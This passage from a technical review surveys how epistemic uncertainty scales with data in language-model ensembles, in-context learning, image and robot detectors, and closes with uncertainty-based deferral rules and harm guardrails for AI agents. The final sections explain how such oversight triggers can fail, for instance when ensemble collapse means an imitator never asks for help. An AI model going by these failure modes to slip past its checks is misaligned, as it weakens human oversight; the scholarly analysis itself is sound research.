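The hidden part also depends on the irreducible loss E, which nobody knows for web text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated E at 0.317 nats per byte, the value at which power laws best fitted the losses of five model families. Their plausible range is 0.260 to 0.334. The upper end is the loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the best model they measured, because E can't be higher than a loss that a real model has reached.

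The measured losses and disagreement of the Delphi models show how much this choice matters:

| Assumed E (nats per byte) | Visible share, 447 million parameters | Visible share, 9.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |
| 0.317 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The share grows with model size for every plausible value of E, but the amount of growth varies greatly with E. The share would shrink if E were below about 0.14 to 0.20, depending on the family. Those values are outside the plausible range, but the range depends on the assumption that the hidden loss follows a power law all the way down to E.

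Predictions for larger models are even more sensitive to E. The fitted laws imply that an ensemble of two Pythia models will predict better than one model with twice the parameters of each member, once each member has somewhere between 3 trillion and 1.6 quadrillion parameters, depending on E.

The researchers also tried using a stronger model's predictions in place of the true distribution, which does not require E. The visible share again rose overall with size in five families. At the largest public sizes, disagreement explained 27% to 54% of the variation in reducible loss between contexts, while the entropy of a single model explained 10% to 27%. For the character models, entropy was the better predictor at every size. A stronger model trained on similar text may make some of the same mistakes, and this method would miss them.

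### What the earlier scaling laws measured

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that the curves measured by Rosso and colleagues are scaling laws only for the part of epistemic uncertainty visible as disagreement. They are right if "epistemic" covers everything a better model could know. In the language models, disagreement captures only about a tenth of the reducible loss, so one can infer little from its exponent about how fast the rest declines.

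The objection is weaker when disagreement is used to test the 1/N law. That law describes how epistemic uncertainty shrinks within a fixed family of models, even if the family does not contain the true model, so it does not include the hidden loss.

Besides the error of a model that is too small, the hidden part includes errors from limited training data and imperfect optimisation that all members share, as the researchers acknowledge. Training the members on different data could make some of these errors visible.

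### Ensembles that share their early training

Training several language models from scratch is expensive. A cheaper method, called late branching, trains one model for a while and then continues it several times with the remaining data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this on the character models. If b is the amount of text before the split and T the total, the share of disagreement lost is approximately

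$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

For a pair of models, this gives:

| Training shared | Computation saved | Disagreement lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 31% |
| 50% | 25% | 63% |
| 90% | 45% | 82% |

The last row is an extrapolation, because the latest split in the experiment came at 62.5% of training. The formula must eventually fail for later splits, because models that shared all their training would be identical and lose all their disagreement, but the formula gives a loss of 86%. Each measurement comes from a single pair of models.

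Late branching changes both the level of disagreement and its scaling exponent. Disagreement fell as model size increased, with an exponent of 0.04 for pairs that split at 62.5% and 0.13 for independent pairs. An engineer who studied only late branches would conclude that model size has little effect on disagreement.

Rewarding disagreement during training did not solve the problem. In one experiment, rewarding the branch for differing from the original model raised the visible part to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its previous level, but the members' predictions became worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the benefit.

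### Fine-tuned adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a large model, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Building an ensemble by training several adapters on the same frozen model takes relatively little compute.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze their character models at 62.5% of training and trained two adapters on the remaining text. The adapters disagreed only 9% to 18% as much as independently trained models. Pairs of models that split at the same point but kept training all their weights disagreed 25% to 38% as much. Larger adapters did not close the gap, and two combined adapters predicted worse than a single model trained in the ordinary way. The adapters used a different optimiser and learning rate, so their small number of weights may not be the only cause of these results.

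The frozen model limits which errors an adapter ensemble can reveal, because every adapter inherits any error that fine-tuning does not correct. Mühlematter and co-workers reported good diversity for adapter ensembles in classification, but their comparison group also shared a pretrained model, so the comparison could not show how much sharing one reduces disagreement.

Rosso and colleagues studied adapters with the Laplace approximation. They fine-tuned Phi-2, a language model from Microsoft, on pairs of questions that may have the same meaning and on school science questions. The uncertainty estimates stayed flat across all training subset sizes. The researchers suggest that the huge pretraining dataset had already saturated the uncertainty, so the comparatively small fine-tuning set made no difference.

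A flat curve can have other causes. If Phi-2 already classified the fine-tuning examples confidently, they would add little precision, and the Laplace estimate could stay near its prior level. The estimate also leaves out uncertainty about the frozen weights.

Not all transformers produce flat curves. When Rosso and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on modular arithmetic, its dropout estimates of epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew from 5% to 90% of all the questions, apart from a slight rise at the end. The pattern became clear only after very long training.

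### Examples in the prompt as data

In in-context learning, a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. N is then the number of examples, and a Bayesian learner's uncertainty about a simple task should shrink at the classical rate.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this with simulated coin flips. They could not inspect a posterior inside the model, so they inferred one from how the model continued the sequence. After 50 heads in 100 flips, a Bayesian with a uniform prior predicts heads with probability 0.500. One more head raises the prediction to 0.505. The posterior variance is this increase times the original prediction, or 0.0024. It would be zero for a learner who was certain about the coin, because another head would not change the prediction.

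The model saw N coin flips and generated N/2 more. Falck and colleagues recorded the share of heads among the generated flips, repeated this many times and measured the interquartile range of the shares, the distance between their 25th and 75th percentiles. This range behaves like a standard deviation, so for a Bayesian it falls as 1/√N.

Epistemic uncertainty fell more slowly than the Bayesian rate in Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when N was small. Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 were closer to that rate. These models date from 2020 to 2023, so the results may not apply to current ones.

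Most of the measured spread is not epistemic. For a fair coin, uncertainty about the coin contributes a variance of about 0.25/N to the share of heads, while chance in the N/2 generated flips contributes 0.5/N. A model that was certain the coin was fair would have no epistemic uncertainty, yet its interquartile range would still fall as 1/√N, at 82% of the Bayesian level. A correct slope is therefore weak evidence that the posterior contracts correctly, but a slope that is too shallow does indicate a problem, because chance alone would produce the correct one.

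Falck and colleagues also tested a more basic requirement, the martingale property. Flips that a model generates contain no new information about the coin, so on average they should not change the model's predictions. With coin flips, most models passed this test over short continuations, but their predictions drifted more often over long ones. With numbers from a Gaussian distribution, all but one model clearly failed in the setting shown in the paper. The researchers conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. If the predictions drift, the spread of the continuations partly measures the drift instead of what the model has learned from the prompt.

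### Can a model be Bayesian enough?

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian but argue that the violations may matter little in practice. A transformer's predictions can change when the examples are reordered, though order should not affect a Bayesian's predictions. They therefore measured the KL divergence between the model's next-symbol prediction and the exact Bayesian one.

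After 256 coin flips, this divergence was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for Qwen2.5-14B, with a small adjustment to keep every probability above zero. In a linear regression task, where Qwen2.5-7B continued a list of number pairs, the divergence fell from 0.39 bits with 25 examples to 0.13 bits with 100. The model's predictions were closer to the Bayesian predictions than to predictions based only on observed frequencies, especially with few examples.

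These errors are small for predicting the next flip, but large compared with the epistemic uncertainty. After 256 flips, a Bayesian's epistemic uncertainty about the next flip is about 1/(2N) = 0.002 nats, or 0.0028 bits, and the two models' errors are roughly seven and four times that. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the models predict well, but does not show that their uncertainty shrinks at the Bayesian rate.

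*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered the same question many times in sequence, with its earlier answers in its context. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with five independently sampled answers removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary for Bayesian behaviour but do not prove it. The repeated answers add no evidence about the question, so the experiment does not measure a contraction rate.

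Another response is to enforce the assumption that the model behaves like a Bayesian. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) relies on this assumption to split a model's uncertainty into two parts, so it encourages predictions that don't depend on the order of the examples and filters out generated data that would violate the assumption.

### Networks trained to imitate a posterior

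General language models learn from ordinary text, so nothing in their training specifies a prior for coin flips. A prior-fitted network instead learns from simulated tasks drawn from a prior that the engineer chooses. The engineer generates examples from each task and trains the network to predict each example from the previous ones. With unlimited data, enough capacity and perfect optimisation, the network's prediction equals the Bayesian posterior predictive distribution. TabPFN applies this approach to tables. It takes a whole training table as input and predicts the missing labels without further training.

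Disagreement between ensemble members is the wrong way to measure epistemic uncertainty in such a network, because the members of a well-trained ensemble would converge on the same predictions, as they did in Young's hidden-bit experiment.

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, recovered the uncertainty from a single network by letting it generate long continuations. They trained a transformer on coin flips with a uniform prior over the probability of heads. With an empty prompt, the shares of heads in its continuations were spread almost uniformly between 0 and 1, matching the prior. After a prompt with 5 heads in 32 flips, the shares closely followed the exact posterior. The standard deviation of the exact distribution falls from 0.29 to 0.064 between these two cases, so the network's uncertainty shrank by about the right amount. Long continuations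 also avoid most of the chance variation in the test by Falck and colleagues.

The contraction rate depends on which prior the network has learned. Suppose it trained on only 100 different coins. If it memorised them, its posterior should settle on one of the 100 values, and its epistemic uncertainty should eventually fall exponentially with N. If it generalised to every possible coin, its uncertainty should fall as 1/N. Aswadi and colleagues confirm earlier findings that transformers switch from memorising to generalising as the number of training tasks grows, even though memorising would give a lower training loss. With an intermediate number of tasks, a network may generalise first and memorise later in training, so its contraction rate could change even if the prompt and the training distribution stay the same.

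Aswadi and colleagues experimented on simulated coin flips, regressions and similar sequences, for which they knew the prior. A real table, however, may come from a process that TabPFN's simulated tasks do not include. Even a perfectly trained network's uncertainty could then shrink with every row while its predictions stayed wrong, as happened when a straight line was fitted to a curved relationship.

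## Trials of uncertainty as a detector of unfamiliar inputs

Epistemic uncertainty can reveal unfamiliar inputs only if it is higher for them than for familiar ones. This depends on where uncertainty starts for each group as well as how fast it falls, so the rate of decline alone does not determine whether detection works.

Suppose a typical familiar input has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.1 nats, which falls with an exponent of 0.5 as the training data grows, and a typical unfamiliar input has 0.3 nats, which falls with an exponent of 0.2. After a hundredfold increase in data, the uncertainties fall to 0.01 and 0.12 nats. If the exponents are swapped, they fall to 0.04 and 0.03 nats, so a detector that treats higher uncertainty as a sign of unfamiliarity would rank the two inputs in the wrong order.

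Detection rates also depend on how much the scores vary within each group. The table assumes that the natural logarithm of the uncertainty is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in both groups.

| | Before | 100 times more data | 100 times more data, exponents swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical familiar input (nats) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Typical unfamiliar input (nats) | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
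| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| Unfamiliar inputs caught by an alarm fixed at 0.2 nats | 66% | 30% | 3% |
| Unfamiliar inputs caught if 5% of familiar inputs trigger the alarm | 29% | 80% | 3% |

With the original exponents, the extra data greatly improve the ranking, but the fixed alarm threshold misses more than twice as many unfamiliar inputs as before. Resetting the threshold solves this. With the exponents swapped, resetting it doesn't help, and the detector is no better than chance by the time the dataset is 39 times its original size. Exact epistemic uncertainty can't fall below a certain level for inputs whose answer the training data don't determine, so this reversal would have to come from the estimator.

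A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. If 10 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, the reset alarm in the middle column catches 8 of them and also goes off for about 500 familiar inputs.

### Corrupted photographs

Rosso and colleagues measured how uncertainty changes on familiar and altered images. They tested their dropout ResNets on CIFAR-10-C, which adds noise, blur, fog and other damage to the CIFAR-10 test photographs at five levels of severity. They also used Markov chain Monte Carlo to compare uncertainty on clean and corrupted photographs for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

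They report that uncertainty follows power laws in N on both clean and corrupted images. They expected uncertainty to be higher on the corrupted images and to decline gradually as new training images covered more of the space of possible inputs. Corrupted photographs therefore differ from the hidden-bit problem, in which familiar data contain no information about the unfamiliar case.

The fitted curves are hard to translate into detection rates because they average over every type and severity of damage. Suppose half the images are only slightly damaged, and their uncertainty falls from 0.10 to 0.05 nats when N grows fourfold. The other half are badly damaged and stay at 0.30 nats. The average falls from 0.20 to 0.175 nats, which gives an exponent of 0.10, although the true exponents are 0.5 for the first half and 0 for the second. AUROC also depends on how much the scores of individual images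 overlap, which can't be determined from two average curves.

A decline in uncertainty on corrupted images can also be correct, because a network trained on more images of dogs may learn to recognise a dog in fog. A test of this kind should therefore plot the network's errors alongside its uncertainty.

### New categories of image

Other benchmarks use images that belong to none of the training classes. For the *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet and computed the AUROC of epistemic scores for "far" and "near" image collections. The far collections were Textures (surfaces and patterns) and iNaturalist (living things). The near collections, SSB-hard and NINCO, contain objects that are easier to confuse with ImageNet's classes.

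Averaged over three runs, deep ensembles and CreRL were clearly better than a single network at detecting inputs very unlike the training data. CreRL trains an ensemble whose members fit the training data to different prescribed degrees, then estimates uncertainty from the range of their predictions. Evidential networks were among the worst methods, which fits the theoretical result that the penalty in their training loss largely determines how uncertain they are.

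A single network was much more competitive at withholding predictions that were likely to be wrong than at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The benchmark used total uncertainty for the first task and epistemic uncertainty for the second, so the two results differ in the uncertainty measure as well as the task. Still, an engineer who wants to catch ordinary mistakes on ImageNet may gain little from training several networks, even if they help to detect new kinds of image.

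Some detectors need only one trained network. The simplest uses the softmax probabilities, the network's ordinary class probabilities, and flags images whose highest probability is low. The energy score uses the logits f₁, …, f_K of the K classes:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

A higher energy suggests an unfamiliar image. Energy can separate images that have the same softmax probabilities. Suppose a two-class network gives one image logits of 10 and 0 and another image logits of 4 and −6. The probabilities are identical, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, but the energies are −10 and −4. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, scores based on logits have tended to beat mutual information even for Bayesian networks. However, adding a constant to all of an image's logits does not change the training loss, so minimizing the loss does not necessarily give familiar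 images low energy.

A feature score measures how far an image's internal representation is from those of the training images. It often uses the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) reviews direct comparisons in which single networks with distance-based scores matched or beat deep ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

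### Plausible probabilities from one network

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that all count as plausible. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, construct one without training an ensemble. They take a trained network and add a constant t to its logit for one class, on every image. They then find how far t can move in either direction before the likelihood of the training labels falls below a fraction α of its original value. If the network gives "cat" a probability p, the shifted probability is

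$$p(t) = \frac{p\,e^t}{1-p+p\,e^t}$$

The lowest and highest allowed values of t give an interval of plausible probabilities for "cat". The method needs only the network's logits, so it also works with models that take a lot of computation to retrain, such as TabPFN and CLIP, a large model that matches images with text. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues report that the method is competitive at detecting unfamiliar inputs and uses orders of magnitude less computation than other methods.

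The construction makes it possible to work out how these intervals change with N. Let v be the average of p(1 − p) over the training images. If training has already found the best constant for each logit, a small shift t lowers the log-likelihood by about Nvt²/2. The largest allowed shift is then

$$|t| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{N v}}$$

and the interval for an image with probability p has a width of about 2|t|p(1 − p). With α = 0.5 and v = 0.01, this gives:

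| | N = 5,000 | N = 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest shift in the logit | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| Width of the interval at p = 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.0083 |

The intervals shrink as 1/√N on both familiar and unfamiliar images, because the same shifts apply to both. If the network becomes more confident on its training images as N grows, v falls and the intervals shrink more slowly on all images.

The interval also depends on the image only through p, so an airplane that the network classifies as a cat with probability 0.99 gets the same interval as a real cat with that probability. If such a method is competitive with ensembles, much of the information needed to score well on the benchmarks may already be in a single network's ordinary probabilities.

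### How size and pretraining affect the scores

Ensemble disagreement can shrink in wider networks without making detection worse. In Kirsch's experiments, AUROC rose slightly as disagreement shrank. Pretraining can be a bigger problem for ensembles than width, because members that share a pretrained model tend to disagree less, as the language-model adapters did.

Pretraining can improve feature-distance scores if the features describe more than the training labels require. Features learned only to separate cats from dogs may not represent wings, while those learned from a wide range of images probably do. Keller and colleagues note that distance scores fail when a network maps familiar and unfamiliar inputs to nearly the same features, a problem called feature collapse. A larger pretrained model may make this less common but does not rule it out.

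### Do classifiers answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label applies, not whether any does. A classifier of cats and dogs can therefore have low uncertainty when shown an airplane. It can also have high uncertainty when shown a blurred photograph of a cat, even though that is a familiar kind of image.

They make a similar argument about feature distance. An airplane may share the few features that the network uses to recognise cats, while an odd-looking cat may lie far from all the training images. Distance in feature space is then a poor guide to whether an image belongs to a new category.

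This sets a limit that more data of the same kind may not remove. Suppose 30% of the unfamiliar images have features with exactly the same distribution as those of familiar images. No score computed from the features can separate them, so even a detector that ranks the other 70% perfectly has an AUROC of

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$$

An ensemble that uses the same frozen features has the same limit, however many members it has.

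Li and colleagues examine several fixes, including larger models and datasets, scores that combine features with logits, Bayesian estimates of epistemic uncertainty, and training on examples of unfamiliar images. They conclude that none removes the mismatch between classifying known categories and recognising unknown ones. They also find fundamental limitations in density models, which estimate how probable an image is under the training distribution and so come closer to what a novelty detector needs.

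Hofman and colleagues give the usual reason for testing epistemic uncertainty on new categories, which is that an input from a distribution the model has never seen is a prototypical case of ignorance. The test is fair if the plausible models disagree about such inputs. It can fail when a cat-or-dog classifier is shown an airplane, because all the plausible models are built on the assumption that every image shows a cat or a dog, and averaging more models that share this assumption does not help.

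A detector may still be useful even if it measures novelty only indirectly. The ImageNet results support this, since deep ensembles detected textures and wildlife better than a single network did. Li and colleagues' argument is compatible with that success, but explains why it might not carry over to another collection whose images share the features of a known class.

If engineers care about mistakes rather than novelty, they don't need an alarm for an unfamiliar photograph that the network classifies correctly. This is a good reason not to judge every detector by novelty benchmarks. But the confident prediction for the airplane is still a mistake, because both available labels are wrong.

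### Unusual inputs, likely errors and changed worlds

Much of this disagreement comes from using one score to answer three different questions: whether an input is unusual, whether the prediction is likely to be wrong, and whether the same input now leads to a different outcome.

| Situation | Unusual input | Likely error | Changed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foggy photograph of a dog that the network recognises | yes | no | no |
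| A blurred photograph from the usual source | no | yes | no |
| An airplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs | yes | yes | no |
| A floor that looks normal but has become slippery | no, until something slides | yes | yes |

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, and concept shift is a change in the outcome for a given input. Even exact epistemic uncertainty can miss concept shift if the model assumes that the relationship between inputs and outcomes never changes.

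In the parcel example, the epistemic uncertainty never reveals that the parcel has been swapped. After 10,000 readings with a standard error of 1 gram each, the posterior standard deviation of the parcel's weight is 0.01 grams. If someone then swaps the parcel for one that is 50 grams heavier, the posterior standard deviation stays at 0.01 grams, and the next reading makes it slightly smaller. However, that reading will differ from the prediction by about 50 grams, which is 50 times the scale's usual error, so the prediction error reveals the swap immediately.

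### A robot on a slippery floor

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested whether ensemble disagreement can be used to detect a change in a robot's surroundings. They used DINO-WM, a world model, which is a network that predicts how the surroundings will respond to the robot's actions. A planner can use these predictions to evaluate actions before the robot moves.

In the simulated task Push-T, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. A frozen pretrained network converts each camera frame into features, and a predictor estimates the next features from the last three frames and the robot's actions. Khan and Šiljak trained three predictors and measured how much they disagreed. A separate small network translated the predicted features into the position of the block, which is 120 pixels wide, so the error could be measured in pixels.

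They ran 200 pairs of simulations, with both simulations in a pair identical until they changed something in one. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its value in the unchanged simulation. "Prediction error in features" measures how far the predicted features were from those of the frame that followed.

| Change | Error in the block's position | Prediction error in features | Disagreement |
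|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor, so the block keeps sliding | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Much higher friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Unseen shove of 80 pixels, at the moment it happens | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |
| Different lighting, same physics | – | – | 1.13 |

On the slippery floor, the predictions became much worse while the ensemble's uncertainty fell. An alarm that went off in 5% of unchanged simulations went off in 2% of those with the slippery floor. Two steps after a block was shoved, when its displacement was clearly visible in the input frames, disagreement between ensemble members had fallen to 0.74 of its normal value, and the alarm went off in 3% of cases. The change in lighting raised disagreement more than any change in the physics did.

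The measuring network's own errors do not explain the result. When Khan and Šiljak corrected for them, the factor by which position error increased on the slippery floor rose from 2.79 to 3.04.

Disagreement better indicated which ordinary situations were difficult. For predictions one step ahead in the unchanged world, its rank correlation with the position error was 0.56, and it identified the worst quarter of predictions with an AUROC of 0.80. Part of this relationship arose because both disagreement and error tend to be higher when the block moves more. Among predictions with equal movement, the correlation was still 0.41.

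This ability weakened when the model predicted further ahead from its own predictions, as a planner requires, and the correlation had dropped to 0.22 by 15 steps. Average disagreement kept growing with the number of steps, so a plot of the averages would make disagreement look more useful for comparing individual plans than it was.

Khan and Šiljak cite an earlier test by Vakalis with a similar model, in which the correlation between disagreement and errors in the features was 0.68 when the robot acted as it would on the task and 0.03 when it acted randomly. Neither result proves that disagreement tracks physical errors, because the features may omit or barely reflect a change that matters to the robot.

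### Why the ensemble missed the change

A small classifier using the pretrained features from three frames could detect the slippery floor with an AUROC of 0.77 and the lighting change with an AUROC of 1.00. The predictors must therefore have failed to use information that the features contained.

To find out what the predictors ignored, Khan and Šiljak removed all signs of motion by replacing the two earlier frames with copies of the current one. On the slippery floor, the block typically moved 46 pixels over the three frames, so removing the motion should have hurt the predictions badly. But the public model's error fell by 2.5%, and the errors of the three newly trained predictors rose by less than 3%. Inserting frames from a different simulation had a much larger effect. The predictors therefore used the content of the earlier frames but hardly used the movement between them.

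The training data explain why. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current frame and the next action are nearly enough to predict what follows. All the training simulations had the same friction. The predictor could therefore fit them well without learning to recognise a sliding block, and adding more simulations of the same kind would not require it to learn this.

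Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more diverse ensemble would not solve the problem, because the members' predictions cannot differ over a feature that none of them uses. This is convincing for networks that differ only in their starting weights and training samples, but less certain for the random prior functions of Osband and colleagues. A fixed random network that takes all three frames as input would respond to motion, and the trained network added to it would have to learn to cancel that response on the training data. The cancellation could fail on unfamiliar motion, and the members' predictions could then differ. Khan and Šiljak list randomised priors among the tests they would run next.

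They also describe disagreement as reflecting the distribution of inputs, and classify the slippery floor as pure concept shift. But the slippery floor also changes the inputs, because a block that slides by itself produces sequences of frames that never occur in the training data. A detector that uses motion could flag these sequences as unusual. Before the block starts to slide, however, no detector that uses only the camera images can detect that the floor has changed.

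The three predictors were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the released model, so the size of their disagreement may not be typical. Comparing each changed simulation with its unchanged partner partly corrects for this, and the released model was similarly insensitive to motion. But the experiment covers only one task and one world model, and because it does not vary N, it does not give a scaling exponent for disagreement on the slippery floor.

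The prediction error in features did respond to the physical changes, as it did in the parcel example. Khan and Šiljak point to a method by Cao and Bansal that builds an alarm on this error. The robot has to act before it can compare the prediction with the result, so the method can stop a robot after its first surprising step but cannot compare several plans in advance.

### Robot policies and unfamiliar situations

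Keller and colleagues studied a robot policy that converts camera images, a written instruction and the robot's position into actions. They measured how well the training demonstrations covered each new situation, instead of training several policies and comparing them.

The score is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel, applied to the policy's internal features. It is close to 1 far from all the demonstrations and close to 0 in situations they contain, regardless of the actions demonstrated there.

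Repeating a demonstration does not lower this score for a different situation, which is useful in a detector. Suppose a new situation has a kernel value of 0.5 with one demonstration and is far from all the others. Its score is 0.75. Adding a thousand copies of that demonstration leaves the score at 0.75, because the copies are no closer to the new situation than the original. A demonstration of the new situation itself would lower the score almost to zero.

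Comparing scores across values of N still requires care. For one version of the score, Keller and colleagues set the kernel's length scale from the typical distance between a demonstration and its √N-th nearest neighbour. This distance usually shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, so the same gap counts as larger. A scaling exponent fitted to these scores would partly reflect the changing length scale.

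They tested the method with SmolVLA, a small policy of this type, on a set of simulated household tasks called LIBERO-10. The method's scores were competitive with the disagreement between two separately trained policies, both for predicting which tasks would fail and for choosing new demonstrations. The fastest version was up to about 50 times faster to compute.

These results are stronger evidence about differences between tasks than about individual situations. Keller and colleagues found that a score does well on the standard evaluation mainly if it separates tasks with few relevant demonstrations from the others. Within one task, chance has a large effect on whether the robot succeeds. For example, if two starting positions have true success rates of 60% and 70%, and the robot tries each ten times, the standard error of the measured difference is 21 percentage points, so a detector could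 rank the positions correctly and still appear wrong.

Keller and colleagues therefore also changed the camera images, the instruction and the robot's recorded state in controlled ways. By scoring each input separately, they identified which one was unfamiliar. Scores computed after the policy had combined its inputs could also detect unfamiliar combinations, such as a familiar instruction paired with a familiar scene it doesn't belong to. For most of the changes, the new scores were at least as sensitive as the disagreement between two policies.

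The policy sometimes succeeded despite an unfamiliar input. The tests also changed only the policy's inputs. Like Khan and Šiljak's ensemble, a score based on coverage cannot detect a change in physics that has no visible sign. For example, a slippery floor and a normal one get the same score if they produce the same first camera frame.

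## Uncertainty as a trigger for caution in reward models and deferral rules

A system can also use an uncertainty estimate to decide what to do, acting when the estimate is low and asking a person or refusing when it is high. An estimate that is too high causes needless questions and refusals, while one that is too low lets the system make mistakes unsupervised.

### Asking a person when plausible models disagree

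Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove a guarantee for a system that learns to act as a human demonstrator would. Earlier theory assumed that such a learner could restart after a mistake, as in a driving simulator. Theirs covers settings with no restarts. At each step, their imitator does the following:

1. It ranks its models of the demonstrator by posterior probability.
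2. It keeps each model whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept model gives it.
4. With the remaining probability θ, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

$$\theta = 1 - \sum_a \min_{\pi\ \text{kept}} \pi(a)$$

Suppose the imitator is learning to drive and has kept two models:

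| | Brake | Drive on | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The proof first shows that the true model probably stays among the kept ones. As data arrive, the inverse of the true model's posterior probability does not rise on average, so the chance that the posterior ever falls below δ times its prior value is at most δ. The imitator keeps every model whose posterior probability is at least α, so a true model with prior probability w stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. With w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, that probability is at least 99%.

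While the true model is in the set, the imitator never takes an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would. If model A is correct, it drives on unasked with probability 0.1. The demonstrator may also choose to drive on when asked, which brings the total to 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13. In general, the total probability of any action is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's. This small excess can add up over many steps, so the guarantee also needs θ to shrink, which happens as the posterior concentrates on models that predict the same actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that

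$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\theta_t^3 \;\le\; \frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

where |𝒜| is the number of possible actions. The questions must therefore become rare, although they need not stop.

With two actions and the values of w and α above, the right-hand side is about 5 × 10¹⁵, so the limit on dangerous events is below 1 only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability under about 10⁻⁷³⁰⁰⁰. The method did far better than this bound guarantees in a simulation where the imitator learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients and had 531,441 models to choose from. Roughly 12,300 of the 32,768 steps called for a recommendation. The imitator asked about 487 questions, and no client quit in 20 runs. For this simulation, the right-hand side would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the models had equal prior probability.

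The guarantee also requires one of the models to match the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen and colleagues consider infeasible in many contexts. Suppose the demonstrator would drive on with probability 0.01, while every kept model gives this action a probability of at least 0.3. The imitator then drives on at least 30% of the time without asking.

### Too many questions or too few

The probability of asking behaves like a distance between predictions, so its scaling exponent is half that of the variance. Suppose the variance falls as N^(−γ), where N is the number of answers the demonstrator has given, and θ equals N^(−γ/2). The total number of questions after t steps is then about

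$$N \approx \left[\left(1+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\right)t\right]^{2/(2+\gamma)}$$

| Exponent γ | Questions in a million steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13,000 |
| 0.5 | 75,000 |
| 0.1 | 540,000 |
| 0 | 1,000,000 |

An imitator with an exponent of 0.1 would still need the demonstrator for more than half of its decisions. The theorem rules out such slow decay in the long run, but its constant is so large that the decay could stay this slow for any practical length of time.

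Collapse has the opposite effect. Suppose an engineer replaces the exact posterior with an ensemble whose members have all learned the average of models A and B. Each member gives "brake" a probability of 0.75 and "drive on" 0.25. Because the members agree, θ is zero and the imitator never asks for help. If A is correct, the imitator drives on two and a half times as often as the demonstrator would.

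Non-identifiable models do no harm if they predict the same action in every situation. If they agree in all past situations but differ in a new one, the imitator is likely to query the demonstrator when that situation arises, and the answer helps to distinguish them.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses distance rather than disagreement as the trigger. Its agent acts alone when the current state is close to states in which it has already asked for help, and otherwise asks. This trigger can still prompt a request for help when disagreement collapses, but the distance measure has to capture the relevant differences between states.

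### Bounding the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to a guardrail that blocks an action if its estimated probability of harm is too high. Averaging over the posterior can hide a plausible theory that predicts disaster, so they look for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic.

Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and give an action a 1%, 30% and 90% chance of causing harm. The guardrail blocks any action whose estimated chance of harm is above 10%.

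| Rule | Estimated chance of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 4.5% | allow |
| Theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability | 30% | block |
| Most pessimistic kept theory, α = 0.5 | 1% | allow |
| Most pessimistic kept theory, α = 0.05 | 30% | block |
| Most pessimistic kept theory, α = 0.005 | 90% | block |

The product rule depends directly on concentration. Bengio and colleagues prove that its estimate is at least the true chance of harm once N is large enough, but they don't calculate how large N must be. Their proof assumes that the examples are independent, that the theories all make different predictions, and that the true theory belongs to a countable set and has positive prior probability.

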